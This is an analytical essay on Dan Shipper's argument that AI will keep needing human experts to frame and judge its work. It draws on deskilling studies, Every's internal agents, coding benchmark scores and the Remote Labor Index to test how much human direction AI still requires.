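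Skills that people already have may fade too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. But spotting a growth takes judgment, so the result suggests that people's ability to check work can weaken along with their ability to produce it.

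On the other side, plenty of people judge work they couldn't do themselves. A conductor can hear that the oboe is flat without being able to play one, though nearly all conductors learned some instrument first. Li's own post is another example. Li wrote it by prompting Claude and reviewing drafts, and mentions redirecting the model "when anecdotes rang false". Li could notice that without writing the sentences, but had to know what a true anecdote would sound like.

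Experience doing the work yourself can also mislead, because what is difficult for a person is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. A model may draft a contract and then miscount mugs. Li asks how anyone can know what is possible without knowing what is difficult, but people learn a model's weak points by using it. Somebody who directs agents every day may see more drafts fail in a month than a writer working alone sees in a year.

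That kind of practice probably teaches people to notice faults that show on the page, but it is less likely to teach the analyst to notice that a market estimate is double the true figure. To catch that error, she needs tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and which, according to Ide and Talamàs, they build up by repeatedly seeing what succeeds and fails in practice. Employers seem to value this knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on it, while young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and manuals.

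But experienced workers start out as juniors. Ide and Talamàs cite research finding that junior analysts at investment banks saw less of senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the juniors. A bank may save money this way for years before it runs short of people who can tell a good valuation from a bad one. A bank also has little reason to prevent this on its own, since the analysts it trains can leave for a competitor.

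The outcome may depend on how people use the tools. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who let it write the code, although the groups were small. An employer could build on this with training much like an apprenticeship, in which new analysts occasionally write a report by hand or work out their own market estimate before they see the agent's. That would take up some of the time the agent saves.

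## Will AI go on needing people to direct it?

Shipper thinks AI will go on needing people to direct it, and he has grown more confident since 2024. But his reasons have changed, and so has the kind of worker he expects to benefit.

### From generalists to experts

In his 2025 Lisbon talk, Shipper applied his idea of the allocation economy to nearly all workers, "from farmers to scientists", according to Web Summit's AI-generated summary. He expected companies to need fewer middle managers, because individual contributors would direct AI tools themselves and software would pull together what people said in meetings. He also thought the change favoured curious generalists, who could explore many fields without specialising in any.

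By May 2026, Shipper was giving specialists more weight. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), he recalls his prediction that working with AI would come to resemble managing people, but his main claim is that "the more we automate, the more expert human work there is to do." At Every, operations staff now submit code, engineers draft articles and marketers make video thumbnails. Each can do some of a colleague's job, but the colleague then has to fix the work. Brandon Gell, the company's chief operating officer, told Shipper on its podcast that he sends code to an engineer named Willy without knowing whether it works. Both men say Willy likes the idea and completely redoes the code.

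This doesn't fit well with Shipper's claim in the 2024 essay that pay was coming to depend less on what people know. Gell can assign a programming task to an AI as easily as Willy can, but Every needs Willy because he knows how to program.

### Why would automation make more work?

Language models learn from finished work, such as code, articles and answered support tickets. Shipper argues that they therefore make past competence easy to obtain, and people start producing far more of whatever used to require it. By 16 May 2026, programmers and their agents had sent 44,469 pull requests (proposed code changes) to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Some 12,430 of them had arrived since 1 April, or about 270 a day. Kubernetes, one of the world's most popular open-source projects, received 5,200 in all of 2022, or about 14 a day.

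Because everybody uses the same few models, the results tend to look alike. Shipper expects people to learn to recognise this sameness and stop valuing it. They then turn to experts for work that fits their own situation, which he thinks a model can't produce unaided because it has learned only from past situations. Some experts build systems to check and improve the large amount of amateur work, while others attempt things that used to take too long. For example, Calif, a small security firm, took five days to find a way to exploit a flaw in the core of Apple's Mac operating system using an Anthropic model. Such work typically takes weeks or months.

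AI has produced a flood of similar work, at least in software, but people don't always want something different. A landlord is usually happy with a standard lease, and a taxpayer with a standard tax return. Demand for something different is probably strongest in writing, design and software products, which Every sells.

Shipper may also be too sure that models are limited to problems people have already solved. He told Platformer that AI "knows how to solve every problem that's ever been solved", but that each user's problem is slightly new. Yet Ashwin Sharma described in Every's newsletter *Sometimes You Have to Delete Everything* (July 2026) how Fable, an Anthropic model, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been unresolved for 87 years. Sharma's conclusion was still close to Shipper's. After reading the mathematician Terence Tao's exchange with ChatGPT about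 the result, Sharma realised that anyone could copy Tao's short questions, but few people could judge the answers. Sharma expects AI to make expertise more valuable "and experts harder to produce".

### What has happened inside Every?

Every grew from about 15 people in the middle of 2025 to around 30 in the spring of 2026, while automating everything it could. Shipper treats this as a sign that automation creates work. In Lisbon, however, he had cited Every's small staff, then 15 people running five businesses, as an example of the allocation economy. AI may both let a small team do a lot and give it reasons to hire. But if Shipper would count either a small staff or a growing one in his favour, neither is strong evidence.

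Every may be hiring simply because it is growing, an explanation Shipper partly accepts. Its business is AI, so an AI boom would bring it customers even if AI were destroying jobs elsewhere. A better test would be to compare the hours of human work that each article or product takes now with the hours it took before.

The details of Every's agents are more informative than its headcount. In one week in May, Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions, took part in about 65 percent of 202 support conversations and closed 81 without a human, leaving 121, or six in ten. Waqqas Mir, who manages customer service, now spends less time on simple requests and more on difficult cases and improving the system. This is the kind of promotion Shipper predicted. But serving the same number of customers takes less human time, and a company that wasn't growing might respond by cutting staff.

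Shipper also argues that agents create work because somebody has to maintain them. One of Every's automations for making PowerPoint presentations has 24 "skills", or sets of instructions for an agent, and 18 scripts, and uses $62 of computing per deck. In July, Every's editor in chief, Kate Lee, wrote in *A Tale of Two Models* (2026) that the consulting team still wouldn't recommend it to most teams. By September, Every's review of Fable 5.1 said readers could hand off a slide deck, move on to other things and expect a great one in an hour or two. So some of this maintenance work may last only until a better model comes out.

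At first Every gave each employee an agent, but it soon went back to agents that serve a team or the whole company. The personal agents fell out of date when their owners gave up on them, and Every now has a team of AI engineers to keep the shared ones working. Shipper expects other companies to do something similar. *The AI paradox*, in Lenny's Newsletter, lists his prediction that each company will have one "super-agent" that all its employees talk to.

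Staff at Every still direct AI for much of the day in programs such as Codex and Claude Code, where a person and several agents can work on the same computer. Shipper's colleague Kieran Klaassen calls this a "sandwich", in which a human sets the task, AI does the work, and a human judges the result. But specialists now do much of the setup and maintenance, so the arrangement looks more like an IT department than a workforce of managers.

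Some of the judging may pass to software too. Every used 30,000 of Lee's past edits to build an agent that copy-edits as she would and learns from her later corrections. Shipper says the agent isn't perfect but spreads her taste through the company and frees her for more interesting work. In September, Every announced in *Evals for Everyone* (2026) that it plans to build a personal benchmark for each employee, turning the corrections people already give AI into tests for grading any model. Shipper expected model managers to be paid partly for their taste, which his company is now trying to capture in software and tests.

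Shipper acknowledged this difficulty on the podcast. People sign employment contracts on the understanding that the company will need them to keep doing the job, he said, but if someone can do it once and an AI can repeat it from then on, the company no longer has to pay that person. He suggested that workers might receive continuing payments for their data, but added that such data often goes stale within weeks. That would limit the payments, but it would help anyone who can supply fresh judgment.

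### The frame and the framer

In his recent writing, Shipper uses "frame" to mean the problem, goal and limits that a person gives a model before it starts. When he writes that "the frame is not the framer", he means that a model can do very well on a task without being a substitute for the person who set it.

His main example is Every's own programming test. Shipper had built Proof, a document editor, by describing what he wanted to an AI, but the editor kept crashing. Two senior engineers, who also used AI, each rewrote it. In the test, an AI model receives the same broken code and a message from an exasperated owner. Every awards up to 100 points, half for simplifying the system and showing that it works correctly.

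The owner's message gives the model a lot of help, even though it sounds simple. In it, the owner proposes a complete rewrite, points to the code that lets people edit together, and asks which rules the program must always obey. Shipper thinks the score would have been close to zero if the owner had only asked the model to fix the recurring errors, because the model would have patched them one by one.

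He makes the same point about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. In one task, the model has to choose a sample for an audit. The prompt already specifies the confidence level, the tolerable error rate and which entities to include, so a person did much of the auditor's thinking before the model began.

When Shipper published the essay, the best score on Every's test was 62, by GPT-5.5. He guessed that models would reach the 80s and 90s within a year. Nineteen days later, Every's *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World* reported a score of 91. The scores below come from Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, from a July review by Every staff writer Parrott.

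| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 |
| Two human engineers | 89 and 96 |

These comparisons are rough because Shipper's company, Every, published one run per model, GPT-5.5 worked from a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, and the testers gave the models different follow-up instructions. They told Fable 5 to build the rewrite, run the tests and check every rule against the code. Shipper had said that asking a model to check its work was an easy way to raise its score. So a person still steered the run that reached the human range, although the published follow-up is only one sentence long.

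Shipper argues that experts will still be needed after a score like this. Once a model can rewrite a program on request, many more people will ask for rewrites, most of them bad. Experts will then have to decide whether a rewrite is worth doing, how much to change and what to do with the existing data. His company, Every, can build a harder test that includes those decisions, models will improve at it, and the cycle will start again.

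GPT-5.6 Sol's low score gives him some support. Parrott reports that it understood the system but built far too much, adding about 12,900 lines of code, and that it is weak at deciding what not to build. But she prefers Fable for that decision, so at least one model is already making progress on the next frame. One of her colleagues has Fable shape the plan and Sol carry it out, which means an AI is doing some of the allocating.

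Shipper compares the cycle to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches a tortoise because it has always moved on by the time he reaches its last position. Humans are the tortoise, with a 50-yard head start. But a real Achilles running twice as fast as the tortoise would catch it after 100 yards, the sum of the gaps he has to close (50 yards, 25, 12.5 and so on). Similarly, an endless supply of new frames won't keep people ahead if models master each one faster than the last.

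In the end, Shipper gives up the race metaphor for a different reason. After the model wins, it stops until someone tells it what to do next.

### Does "someone" mean many people?

Shipper's main argument is that AI waits for people to tell it what to do. He would say that artificial general intelligence had arrived once it made economic sense to keep an agent running all the time. Even then, he thinks, the agent would choose its tasks to serve a goal that a human had given it. A toddler can't summarise a spreadsheet, but he has wants of his own, such as touching a red balloon, holding it in front of a fan and poking it with a fork. Shipper doesn't expect AI companies to build that kind of wilfulness into their products, because customers pay for tools that do as they ask.

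Even if Shipper is right, it follows only that somebody has to set the goals. Some goals already exist. The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old when Fable refuted it, so nobody had to come up with a new problem. Wanting things isn't a scarce skill either, since even toddlers do it. In most companies, a few people choose the aims and many more carry them out. If agents needed nothing but an aim, the owner could give it to them directly, and the need for someone to set goals would protect the owner much better than the staff.

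The number of jobs depends more on how much human judgment it takes to get from the goal to a good result. One of Parrott's examples suggests this amount is shrinking. Arielle Shipper, Every's head of operations, asked three models to combine data from 46 files with an existing spreadsheet and analyse it. GPT-5.5 produced something unusable. Sol flagged missing information and returned seven questions, each with a recommended answer, so she could approve or correct its suggestions instead of working everything out herself. But she later found a serious calculation error in another of Sol's analyses, so she still had to check its work.

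In the essay, Shipper limits his claim to expert knowledge work, the only kind he can observe at Every. He was less careful on the podcast, where he promised that people who "ride the models" by learning to use each new one will have a job and needn't worry. Gell asked whether the argument held for a mature company of 8,000 or 10,000 people, and brought up ClickUp, which had just dismissed roughly 22 percent of its staff. Shipper guessed that ClickUp was doing badly, and said that struggling companies reorganise and then blame AI.

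He had also used AI to collect posts by customer service workers, and found stories of companies that fired people and asked them back two months later. These stories show that employers can automate too quickly, but not how often they regret it.

Newton, who interviewed Shipper for Platformer, wrote that Shipper's explanation may be good news for jobs, "at least for as long as it holds true." A writer on the Ethical Psychology blog agreed more readily with the main claim, that automation creates demand for expert judgment, but thought Shipper underestimated the mental effort of supervising AI, ignored the need for formal training and played down automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine that sounds right. If so, experts may be in demand but still supervise AI badly.

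Another reason the blog gives for why psychologists will matter is that therapy depends on a relationship between two people. Shipper makes a similar point about call centres, where many callers try to get past the machine to a human. This preference could save many jobs, but the people in them would be talking to patients and customers, and might direct very little AI.

### How much direction does AI need now?

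In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Few organisations have better models or more people who know how to use them, so this is good evidence that AI still needs direction. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because a change that needed one typed correction counts the same as one that took an engineer all day.

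Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on whole projects from real, paid freelance work. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

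By Mollick's rule, this rise makes many more projects worth handing to an agent, even though it still fails at most of them. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first saves time only if instructing it, waiting and checking the result take less than 15 minutes in total. At 41.3 percent, the limit is just over four hours.

DeepMind's figure and the index are compatible, because almost all work can need some human direction even as the amount it needs falls sharply. The client on a freelance project has also already decided what to order, so the index mostly measures work that has already been framed. The client remains as Shipper's framer, while the freelancer, often an expert in the kind of work Shipper has in mind, may lose the job unless clients respond to cheaper work by ordering much more of it or by hiring experts for harder projects.

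The index also allows a rough test of Shipper's 2024 forecast that AI would take over small skills before whole tasks, "for a while, at least". He seems to have been right about the order. In October 2025, 21 months after the essay, the best agent still fell short on more than 97 percent of whole projects, although people had long been using AI for summaries and emails. Thirteen months later, the best agent matched or beat the professional on about two projects in five, so the period Shipper described had ended for some whole projects but not for most.
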